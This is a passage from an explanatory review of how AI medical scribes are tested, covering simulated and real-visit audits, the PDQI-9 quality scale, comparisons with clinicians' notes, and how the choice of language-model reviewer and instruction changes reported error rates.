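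Simulation also lets researchers run several products on exactly the same conversation and include difficulties on purpose. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, two scribes recorded the same visits between 16 specialists and actors at a US Veterans Health Administration centre. Some scenarios included a translator, a family member or noisy interruptions. An auditor of live visits would have to wait for such problems to occur, and would rarely have two scribes in the room.

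Tests that give a scribe little or no patient history are less realistic. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, doctors treated every case as a new patient with minimal history on file, so the test can't show how a scribe handles a follow-up visit in which doctor and patient refer to things they both already know. Missing records can also create errors. Fox and colleagues gave the three scribes they tested no patient records, and some notes contained invented identities and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error, which a record would have helped prevent, reduced the share of notes with a verified error from 31% to 25%.

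Fully scripted conversations may be easier for scribes than improvised ones. In the same study, 43% of notes from PriMock57, where doctors and patients improvised around a case card, contained a verified error. The figure was 18% for scenarios the researchers had written, even though they had filled them with details that scribes tend to mishandle. The conversations also differ in other ways, so the script may not explain the whole gap.

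Live recording can also distort the conversation. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, researchers recorded 68 real visits to an orthopaedic office. To protect privacy, the physician avoided saying patients' names, dates of birth and the dates of earlier operations. A note without the date of an operation would be faithful to the recording, but less useful than one from an ordinary visit.

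Another problem with public test material is that developers can use it too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products, warns that vendors may have trained their systems on public recordings similar to the test files. At least one developer, the US company Included Health, has used the 57 consultations in PriMock57 itself to compare transcription services and develop its scribe's prompts, according to *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025). A high score on PriMock57 would therefore be weak evidence of how well that scribe handles new patients.

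## What human reviewers have found in AI medical notes

In four audits, people checked AI notes against a script, a transcript, a list of facts or their own memory of the visit. Omissions were the most common error in all four. The main results have different denominators, so readers can't use them to rank the products.

| Audit | Notes | Consultations | Who looked for errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
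| Biro | 44, from two scribes | 11 scripts based on real visits | The medical residents who had read the doctor's part | 127 errors, in 70% of notes |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, from five scribes | 14 simulated visits | Researchers with lists of key elements | 26.3% of elements missing or wrong |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, mostly from one language model | 25 mock consultations | Two doctors per note, with the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
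| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from one scribe | Real visits | The physician who had seen the patient | 18% of notes with an omission, 11.5% with an invented detail |

### Simulated consultations

The two scribes in Biro's study made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the types of error differed. Omissions made up 83% of the first scribe's errors and 54% of the second's. The second scribe produced 15 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text, compared with 4 for the first. A hospital comparing only the totals would miss that doctors would mostly have to add missing information to the first scribe's notes, but would also have to delete text from the second's.

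A senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, and two researchers read all the patients' lines, so the scribes probably had an easier task than in a clinic. The count also includes only the errors that the residents noticed.

Anderson and colleagues tested four paid AI scribes and a free one between December 2024 and February 2025. They played recordings of medical visits, which lasted 13 minutes on average, to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors in the notes.

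| Scribe | Transcript errors per visit | Key elements missing or wrong | Errors per note that could cause moderate or severe harm | Quality score (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 16.7% | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| B | 6.3 | 23.2% | 1.9 | 38.4 |
| C | 20.9 | 22.1% | 1.4 | 39.4 |
| D | 22.1 | 23.3% | 3.0 | 35.5 |
| E (free) | No transcript | 46.1% | 6.2 | 32.3 |

The free scribe raises the average considerably. Without it, the share of elements missing or wrong falls from 26.3% to about 21%.

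More accurate transcripts did not always lead to more accurate notes. Scribes C and D made more than three times as many transcript errors as A and B, yet C's notes were slightly more accurate than B's. Only about a fifth of the transcript errors affected the notes. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model can partly compensate for transcription errors.

The scribes also failed on different facts. All five got the same 36% of the elements right and the same 4% wrong, but each of the rest was right in some scribes' notes and wrong in others'. An audit of one product is therefore a poor guide to which facts another will get wrong.

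Thirteen errors across the 70 notes could have caused severe harm or death, and nine of them involved omissions. In one case a pregnant patient said she was allergic to aspirin, and two scribes left the allergy out. In another, the patient had a dangerous complication of diabetes and the doctor observed lethargy, a sign that the complication was affecting the brain. Scribe D omitted the lethargy and scribe E wrote that the patient was alert.

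In an earlier test on the same 14 simulated visits, Kernberg and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 each transcript three times with a one-sentence instruction to write a note. The notes averaged 23.6 errors, 86% of them omissions. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a general chatbot with almost no guidance. The repetition is still instructive because the model got 53% of the elements right in all three attempts and nearly 30% in only one or two. An omission in a single note may therefore be partly due to chance, and an audit that generates each note only once can't distinguish chance from a consistent weakness.

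Omissions aren't always the most common error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a February 2026 study, tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and 36 of those were incorrect entries rather than omissions. For example, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and replaced dutasteride, a prostate drug, with solifenacin, a bladder drug. A medication history is largely a set of fields to fill in, so a scribe is probably less likely to omit details from it than from a note that summarises a whole conversation.

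### One model with different instructions

The rates that Asgari and colleagues published are averages over 18 experiments, including some designs that they rejected. They used GPT-4 and the same 25 transcripts from PriMock57 each time, but changed the instructions or the steps between transcript and note. Fifty doctors took part in the checking, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. These are the totals for four of the designs, each with 25 notes:

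| Design | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured instructions with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed fields with similar style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The style rules required the model to include important symptoms that the patient had denied, preserve quantities, and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. The design that listed the facts first alone produced more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study, so the 1.47% average does not estimate how often any particular product invents things.

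Across all the experiments, 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications and 30% contradicted something in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, where a colleague might act on them directly.

The best results may be optimistic because the researchers revised their instructions after seeing the errors in these 25 consultations, then measured the improvement on the same 25. A fresh set would have tested whether the revisions also worked for other patients. Asgari and colleagues also had a commercial interest, since they worked at Tortus AI, a London company whose product already used the first instructions they tested.

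Different language models produced different results from the same instructions in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a July 2026 study. An audit of a scribe may therefore go out of date when the vendor changes the model or the instructions.

### Real visits

Taylor and colleagues studied a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Each physician was supposed to rate about 20 of their own drafts, but the median was 11. Besides omissions and invented details, the physicians found real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3% of the drafts.

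In 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%), the physician rated an error's severity 4 or 5, meaning it could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. At the same rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error, but this projection is rough because the physicians didn't choose the 356 drafts at random.

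Taylor and colleagues describe the other 94.7% of drafts as free from significant errors. But the false statement that a patient was on methadone had a severity of only 3, so it didn't count as significant. 68% of the drafts had no errors beyond those that the physicians rated as negligible.

In the UC Davis study, nine drafts contained serious inventions and seven contained serious omissions. But Asgari and colleagues found more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. The UC Davis numbers are small, and the two studies graded severity differently. The UC Davis physicians also reviewed the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions that Asgari's doctors could find in the transcript.

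The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe early, which may have made them more forgiving or more attentive than their colleagues. The ratings apply to the drafts before editing. Among drafts with available editing data, the physicians left about 15% unchanged.

### The PDQI-9 quality scale

Many evaluations score notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) instead of counting errors. A reader gives the note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. The total runs from 9 to 45. Some researchers drop "up to date" and add freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias, which makes ten items and a maximum of 50.

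Accuracy is only one of the nine items. If a note contained a dangerous dose but was otherwise excellent, a reader could give it 1 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other eight items, for a total of 41 out of 45.

Anderson and colleagues measured note quality with PDQI-9 scores, which don't track the errors well. Scribe A had the lowest error rate but scored below B, C and D. The five scribes averaged 36, even though about a quarter of the key elements were missing or wrong. Kernberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which a score of 36.6 corresponded to notes that readers called "good or excellent".

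Raters also apply the PDQI-9 scale differently. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested it on emergency department notes in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*. Some raters gave consistently lower scores than others, and the scores did not distinguish good notes from poor ones. Gupta, who works for Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe, points out in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* that the original 2012 validation used nine inpatient notes from three patients' charts.

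Scores on individual items can still be informative. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 16 specialists rated two scribes. The average total was 36.2 out of 50, and thoroughness scored lowest. Thoroughness also scored lowest in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a November 2026 study in which physicians and psychologists gave their scribe's notes an average of 4.3 out of 5. Both results are consistent with the error counts, in which omissions are the most common error.

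In focus groups, the 16 specialists described the problems behind the low scores. One described a note that recorded that the patient had no allergies, although nobody had asked about them. Another, a neurologist, complained that the scribes stated a definite diagnosis when the doctor was still considering several.

### Human notes written from the same recordings

An error rate for AI notes is hard to interpret unless we know how often people make the same mistakes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison by Ashok Reddy and colleagues for the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from audio recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes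 on the ten-item PDQI-9 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

The human notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the averages for three:

| Case | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
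| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

The lowest possible score is 10, so the AI notes for the back-pain case did very badly. Background noise is an obvious possible cause, but this was the only one of the five recordings that had it, so the study can't separate its effect from other difficulties in the case. The clinicians apparently coped with the noise, since their notes for this case scored higher than their notes for the other two. The average also doesn't show whether all eleven AI scribes struggled or a few produced almost nothing usable.

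Some of the other recordings were also deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech and that the patient and clinician wore masks in another. Across all the cases, according to HealthDay (2026), the AI notes fell furthest behind in thoroughness, by an average of 1.23 points out of 5, followed by organisation and usefulness, by about one point each.

The study had three human notes for each case and six raters, so one particularly good or bad writer could noticeably shift the human average. The clinicians also weren't writing under clinic conditions, as Federal Practitioner notes. A doctor in clinic may have another patient waiting, or may write the note hours later from memory, so the human notes in the study were written in unusually favourable circumstances. Nobody edited the AI drafts, although doctors are supposed to edit them. The researchers'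 contracts also prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so a hospital can't find out whether its own scribe was one of the better ones.

A study by Suki, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues), produced a much closer result. It used recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024. Physicians who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts, and Suki's AI scribe wrote notes from the same material. Two reviewers in the relevant specialty compared each pair without knowing which was which.

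| Measure | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination present | 20% | 31% |
| Accurate (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Average of all items | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Reviewers' overall preference | 39% | 47% |

The 20% figure is useful because these physicians had only the recording, the transcript and a little background information, so they can't have been describing something they saw at the visit. Some of the supposed hallucinations may still have been reasonable medical inferences. Reviewers recorded only whether a note contained a hallucination, not how many it contained or how serious they were.

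Five physicians, one per specialty, wrote all the human notes, and the choice of writer seems to have affected reviewers' preferences. The two reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's note in 88% and 65% of cases, compared with 30% and 10% for the two in general medicine.

Palm and colleagues found the AI notes more thorough than the human ones, whereas thoroughness was the AI scribes' biggest weakness in the Veterans study. Part of the difference may come from the recordings, since Palm and colleagues excluded audio that was too poor to transcribe, while the Veterans study deliberately included noise and masks. Suki's scribe, which Palm's team tested, may also have been better than the average of the eleven in the Veterans study. Everyone on Palm's team had commercial ties to Suki and so had a reason to want a good result, although they also reported a higher hallucination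 rate in the AI notes.

### Did the reviewers agree?

Palm and colleagues report high agreement between reviewers on most items, but their measure is lenient. It compares the spread of the reviewers' scores with the spread expected if they had chosen scores at random:

**Agreement (rWG)** = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random scores)

Palm and colleagues count agreement between reviewers above 0.7 as high. Most average scores in their study were around 4 out of 5, so two reviewers could reach "high" agreement while disagreeing about which notes were better. The measure compares the variance of the reviewers' scores with the variance of random scores, which is 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. If one reviewer gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, the variance is 0.5 and the agreement is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

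Suki has since criticised the PDQI-9. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality* describes a later company study of 84 paired notes, in which reviewers disagreed about what counted as a hallucination and rated accuracy unreliably. Palm and colleagues had reported an agreement of 0.94 on hallucinations. If reviewers can't reliably recognise hallucinations, the gap between 20% and 31% is less certain than it looks.

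Suki benefits from discrediting the scale because it is exploring a replacement. But Walker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017, before AI scribes were in wide use.

### Human notes written in clinic

AI scribes do better when compared with the notes that doctors write during ordinary work. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, one by the clinician and one by the scribe. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The scribe scored higher on organisation and thoroughness, while the clinicians scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67).

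This is the opposite of the Veterans result, and a plausible reason is that people wrote their notes under different conditions. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, and the scribes, patients and raters also differed.

Error counts also suggest that notes written by humans are a weak standard of comparison. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* used recordings of Veterans Affairs visits and found that only 15 of 49 clinicians' notes fully covered the medical issues that patients raised. For psychosocial issues, the count was 22 of 49 when the patient raised them and 45 of 49 when the clinician did. Nearly half the notes contained something that reviewers could not verify from the transcript, yet the average PDQI-9 score for accuracy was 4.0 out of 5.

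The same paper cites an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false findings per visit. Biro's scribes averaged 2.0 omissions per note, and about 0.5 additions and wrong outputs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the two teams had different cases and different standards for what a note should contain. The actors' visits could also include examination findings that a doctor observed but didn't say aloud.

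Asgari and colleagues claim that their best designs made fewer errors than people. They compare their results with a published average of one error and four omissions per human note. Their fixed-field design averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions, which is lower on both counts even with minor errors included. But the human average comes from the earlier study of mock consultations, in which clinicians agreed poorly on the number of omissions. Stricter reviewers might have found more omissions in either set of notes.

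## How the counting method changes the error rate

Human audits disagree about how many errors scribes make and which kinds are most common, partly because the scribes differ and partly because the auditors count differently. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues measured how much the counting method alone can change the results. They counted the errors that three commercial scribes made, then reviewed a sample of the same suspected errors under a different instruction.

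### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

Of the 142 consultations, 57 came from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C listened to audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote each note in two formats. Three notes are missing for one consultation, which leaves 565 notes.

Language models did the counting in three stages:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
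2. The same model rated the importance of each suspected error. The researchers dropped the ones it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining suspected error. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618.

Claude Opus 5 doesn't seem to have favoured its own suggestions when reviewing them. It rejected 90.6% of them, while GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%.

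Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one confirmed error. The rate was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C, so a single bad product doesn't explain the overall rate. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the scribes on these figures, partly because Scribe A worked from text, which ruled out speech recognition errors.

Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%, because 37 of the 177 notes with errors had no other kind. Access to the patient's file would probably have prevented some other errors too, so 24.8% shouldn't be taken as the error rate of a scribe that has it.

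Two clinicians checked random samples of the confirmed errors. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study upheld 12 of 12. Few of the 618 confirmed errors are therefore likely to be false alarms, although the two samples total only 33. Nobody checked the 7,780 suspected errors that the importance filter removed, and the number of errors the searches missed is unknown.

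### The largest clusters

Fox and colleagues grouped the confirmed errors into 17 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions. The table lists the five largest, and its third column shows the estimated number of distinct errors.

| Cluster | Findings | Distinct errors, roughly | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | The doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose |
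| Invented identity | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The note gave the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | The pain "started yesterday", and the note dated it to August 9, 2026 |
| Examinations recorded for telephone calls | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note described a rash that the doctor could not have seen |

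In one of the identity errors, a patient introduced himself as John Smith and the note called him "a 32-year-old woman". In each of these errors, the scribe filled a gap with something specific instead of leaving it blank. The researchers didn't count how often the scribes left gaps blank, so we can't tell from these errors how often scribes fill them.

The invented dates are less clearly errors. The scribes seem to have calculated the date of "yesterday" from the day the researchers played the recording. In a clinic, that would be the day of the visit, so the date could well be right.

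All the missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, in both of its note formats, so they probably reflect how that product builds a note. The invented examinations in telephone consultations came only from Scribes B and C. Fox and colleagues can't say what share of telephone consultations led to an invented examination, because the test material doesn't reliably label which consultations were by telephone.

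Under the written rubric, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical. The importance filter and the reviewers had already removed most of the minor ones, so this doesn't mean that most scribe errors are critical. The counting method affected the severity figures as well as the total.

### The same suspected errors under four standards

A review standard is the instruction or threshold a reviewer uses to decide whether a suspected error counts. The 31.3% figure is based on a strict standard, under which the models had to reject a suspected error if they were uncertain or had any defensible reason to reject it, such as paraphrase, normal documentation practice, justified clinical inference or lack of clinical importance.

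For the experiment, Fox and colleagues drew 115 notes, about a fifth of the total, and had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 suspected errors in them again under a lenient instruction. The model now had to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

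Claude Opus 5 confirmed 121 of the suspected errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. All 902 verdicts that changed went from rejected to confirmed.

The researchers had also stored each model's separate verdicts from the original count, so they could compare four standards on the same notes:

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with at least one | Confirmed errors per note | Omissions as a share of confirmed errors |
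|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 | 33.9% |
| Both models, strict, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 | 28.2% |

Depending on the counting method, a vendor could report that 28% of the 115 notes contain errors and a critic could report 97%, without either miscounting.

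That range probably exaggerates how much ordinary audits differ, because the two instructions, to reject anything doubtful and to accept minor and arguable points, are close to opposite extremes. The eightfold increase in confirmed errors also depends on the low starting rate. From 9.3%, even accepting everything would have produced only an elevenfold increase.

Given the same strict instruction and the same evidence, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. A vendor could therefore publish its full instruction and still halve its reported error rate by choosing a different model to apply it.

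Using both models didn't average out this difference. The combined panel flagged the same share of notes as Claude Opus 5 alone, because GPT-5.4 usually sided with Claude Opus 5 when the two disagreed (531 of 812 times in the full count). So even when several models check the results, the rate may depend mainly on one of them.

The instruction changed the confirmation rate much more for some kinds of error than for others. For text under the wrong heading, the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of the suspected errors in the sample and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is easy to defend as a matter of style, but most reviewers would still move it when correcting the note.

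### Why strict review removes omissions

In the full count, the panel confirmed 6.1% of the suspected omissions but 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. These are the three kinds of error that it confirmed most often and the three that it confirmed least often:

| Suspected error | Number reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
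| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can check whether a dose is wrong by comparing the number in the note with the one in the transcript. For an omission, the reviewer can use the transcript to confirm that somebody mentioned the fact, but must also decide whether the note needed it. That decision is usually arguable, and the strict instruction requires reviewers to reject arguable cases.

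Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reread 40 of the rejected omissions and classify the reasons:

- In 17 cases the fact was not important enough.
- In 10 cases it appeared somewhere else in the note.
- In 9 cases a note of this kind didn't need it.
- In 3 cases the panel had wrongly rejected a real omission.
- In 1 case the fact wasn't in the transcript at all.

The physician on the team looked at ten of the 40, including the three supposedly wrong rejections, and called none a real omission but could not judge two. Most of the ten items showed only part of the note, so this check provides little evidence about facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor with a stricter rule about headings would count some of those as errors.

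The panel confirmed 15.3% of the omissions it had rated highly important, almost the same as the 15.7% for highly important suspected errors of all kinds. But it gave that rating to a smaller share of omissions than of suspected errors overall.

Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 143 of 618 confirmed errors (23.1%). In the audits by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg, where people identified the errors, omissions made up 54% to 86%. Fox and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the counting method, not to better scribes.

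Their own data show that the strict instruction can explain only part of the gap. If the panel had confirmed suspected omissions as often as suspected fabrications, the omission search would have contributed about 315 confirmed errors instead of 78. Omissions would then have made up about 44% of the total, still below the lowest human figure. In the 115-note sample, accepting every suspected error would have given an omission share of only 31%.

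The searches probably account for some of the rest. Only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for omissions. Anderson's and Kernberg's reviewers worked from lists of facts that the notes should contain, which makes missing facts easy to spot. Fox and colleagues found in their companion study that language models are poor at noticing missing information without such a list, so the searches may have overlooked some omissions. The scribes were also newer than the ones in the human audits and may omit less, but none of the studies tested this by putting old and new scribes through the same review.

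The scribes in the census look more typical when both omission rates use the same denominator. Of their notes, 15.4% had a confirmed omission, compared with 18% in the UC Davis pilot. But a more lenient standard for confirming omissions would have raised the 15.4%, so the two rates may be close by coincidence.

### Two vendors found the same dependence

*Beyond Literal Summarization* tested an LLM judge under two sets of rules on notes from 100 consultations. The judge is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. When it had to count anything in the note that nobody had directly stated as a hallucination, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences, the rate was 9.1%. Human annotators produced a rate of 10.4%.

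Besides changing the instruction, the researchers gave the second judge a database of medical terms and drug names and let it check each statement against facts from every section of the note. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the fall came from the new rules. The similar averages also don't prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same statements.

An audit that a vendor describes as "strict" could find more errors or fewer, depending on what the vendor means by the word. A judge that demands explicit evidence for every statement in the note finds more. Fox and colleagues' reviewers were strict about what they counted as an error, so they found fewer.

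Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported two error rates for one product in *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*. According to Fox and colleagues, the study covered 385 simulated consultations across five countries, and all its authors had ties to the vendor. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians who read the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2%. The two rates don't show whether the clinicians missed errors or saw them and thought them too trivial to report.

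### Clinicians don't provide a fixed standard

Fox and colleagues gave their two clinicians 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rated as highly important but rejected, mixed in with confirmed errors. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. In one, the note presented a doctor's speculation about a patient's medicines as a confirmed list.

This suggests that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient one. The panel confirmed only 317 of the suspected errors it had rated as highly important and rejected 1,697. If clinicians would count even half of the rejected ones as errors, the strict count excluded more than twice as many important errors as it included.

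The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 possible errors they were shown. They may have been right each time, or they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The test included no deliberately false reports of errors, which could have shown the difference.

Clinicians in Bergman's study had to find errors themselves and found few. Those in Fox's study judged errors that someone had already pointed out, and accepted nearly all of them as real. The studies used different notes, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, a doctor's verdict probably depends on the task as well as the note, and "checked by clinicians" can mean two very different standards.

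Clinicians also disagree with one another on the same task. In *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (2026), another study by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, which uses the same scale as kappa. With agreement that low, replacing one clinician with another could change a scribe's error rate even if the instruction stayed the same.

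### Whether error rates still mean anything

The auditor's standard affects a scribe's error rate but doesn't fully determine it. A note that halves a prescribed dose, for example, is wrong under both the strict and the lenient standard. In the sample, the lenient reviewer counted all 134 errors that the strict panel had confirmed. They disagreed about the 889 that the reviewer added.

The strict rate estimates how many notes contain an error that is hard to defend, while the lenient rate estimates how many notes a careful reader would want to change. A hospital worried about patient harm may care more about the strict rate, and one planning how much time doctors will need for corrections may care more about the lenient rate. Hospitals need to know which rate they have been given before they can make much use of it.

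An auditor can compare error rates for two scribes if the consultations, instruction and reviewer are the same for both. Real differences show up under a fixed method, as they did between the two scribes in Biro's audit.

Even then, a ranking may hold only for the chosen standard, so buyers should be wary if an auditor has tested it under only one. Under the strict standard, the share of suspected errors that were confirmed was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient standard, it was 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places. They also swapped places in the full count when the researchers left out invented identities and dates.

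Error rates are also hard to compare over time, because vendors update the reviewing models as well as the scribes. An earlier panel that Fox and colleagues built from older models confirmed 37.3% of its suspected errors, while the final panel confirmed 10.5%. The notes and the search method changed too, so the models may not explain the whole difference. But a hospital that updated its reviewer between two audits could mistake the effect of that update for an improvement in its scribe. It could avoid this by using the same model version to review both the old and new notes. The searches and reviews for all 565 notes cost about $530, so expense shouldn't be the main obstacle.

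Chance also affects the measured error rate, even when the counting method is fixed. The 115-note sample gave a rate of 27.8%, with a statistical uncertainty range of 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two scribes whose true rates differ by ten percentage points. Fox and colleagues ran their panel only once, so they don't know how much its verdicts would vary on a second run.

Other researchers can apply the published instructions to new notes, but they can't repeat the original experiment because Fox and colleagues withheld the notes, citing the vendors' terms of service. They also didn't name the products. Their employer, the evaluation company Composo, benefits if buyers distrust an error rate reported on its own. The two vendor studies came from companies with different commercial interests and found a similar effect, which makes the general finding easier to believe.

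The 31.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in clinics, because no real patients took part and real consultations tend to be longer and messier. The figure also depends on the mix of improvised and scripted consultations.

The census has no human-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether the scribes did worse than doctors would have. A human error rate from another study wouldn't solve this, because it would depend on that study's own review standard. A fair comparison needs one reviewer to check both sets of notes under the same instruction, preferably without knowing who or what wrote them.

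## Whether software can detect the errors

A hospital with thousands of AI notes can't have a doctor check each one against its transcript, so researchers have built software to do it. Most of these checkers look in the transcript for support for what is in the note, so they can find an invented allergy but not a missing one.

### Word overlap with a reference note

The oldest automatic checks count shared words. ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, measures how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference that a person wrote. Wu, Xie and colleagues still used it to score summaries in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025).

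Suppose the reference note says "The patient denies chest pain". A draft that says "The patient reports chest pain" contains four of the five reference words, for a score of 80%. A draft that says "No pain in the chest" contains only three, for a score of 60%, so the wrong draft scores higher than the correct one. ROUGE also needs a reference note. A new consultation doesn't have one, and existing reference notes may contain errors, like those in PriMock57 and ACI-Bench.

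### Entailment and question-answering checks

Later checkers compare the draft with the source instead. Some, such as SummaC (2022), use an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to estimate whether the source supports each sentence of the draft. Others, such as QAFactEval (2022), turn the draft into questions, for example "What dose of amoxicillin?", answer them from the source and compare the answers with those in the draft.

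Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested several checkers on AI summaries of the ACI-Bench consultations. They adjusted each checker so that it should miss an unsupported sentence in no more than about 15% of summaries. To meet that target, an entailment model had to flag 48% of all sentences, and AlignScore, a model built to check factual consistency, had to flag 66%. A language model, GPT-5-mini, had to flag only 14%. About 4% of the sentences were unsupported, so a reader using the entailment model would mostly be checking supported sentences.

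GPT-5 produced the labels that defined a correct answer, which may have favoured the smaller model from the same family. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to flag only 17%, so shared origins don't fully explain the advantage of language models.

### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence such as "two weeks of right knee pain with no injury" contains several claims, and one can be wrong while the rest are right. FActScore (2023) therefore splits a text into short claims and reports the share that a source supports. This is the faithfulness formula from earlier, with software splitting and checking the claims.

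VeriFact, from Stanford University, applies the idea to hospital records. It retrieves the facts in a patient's record that bear on each claim, and a language model then checks whether those facts support the claim (*VeriFact*, 2025). To test it, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues collected 13,070 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays (*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, 2026). At least three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, and the majority label usually served as the correct answer.

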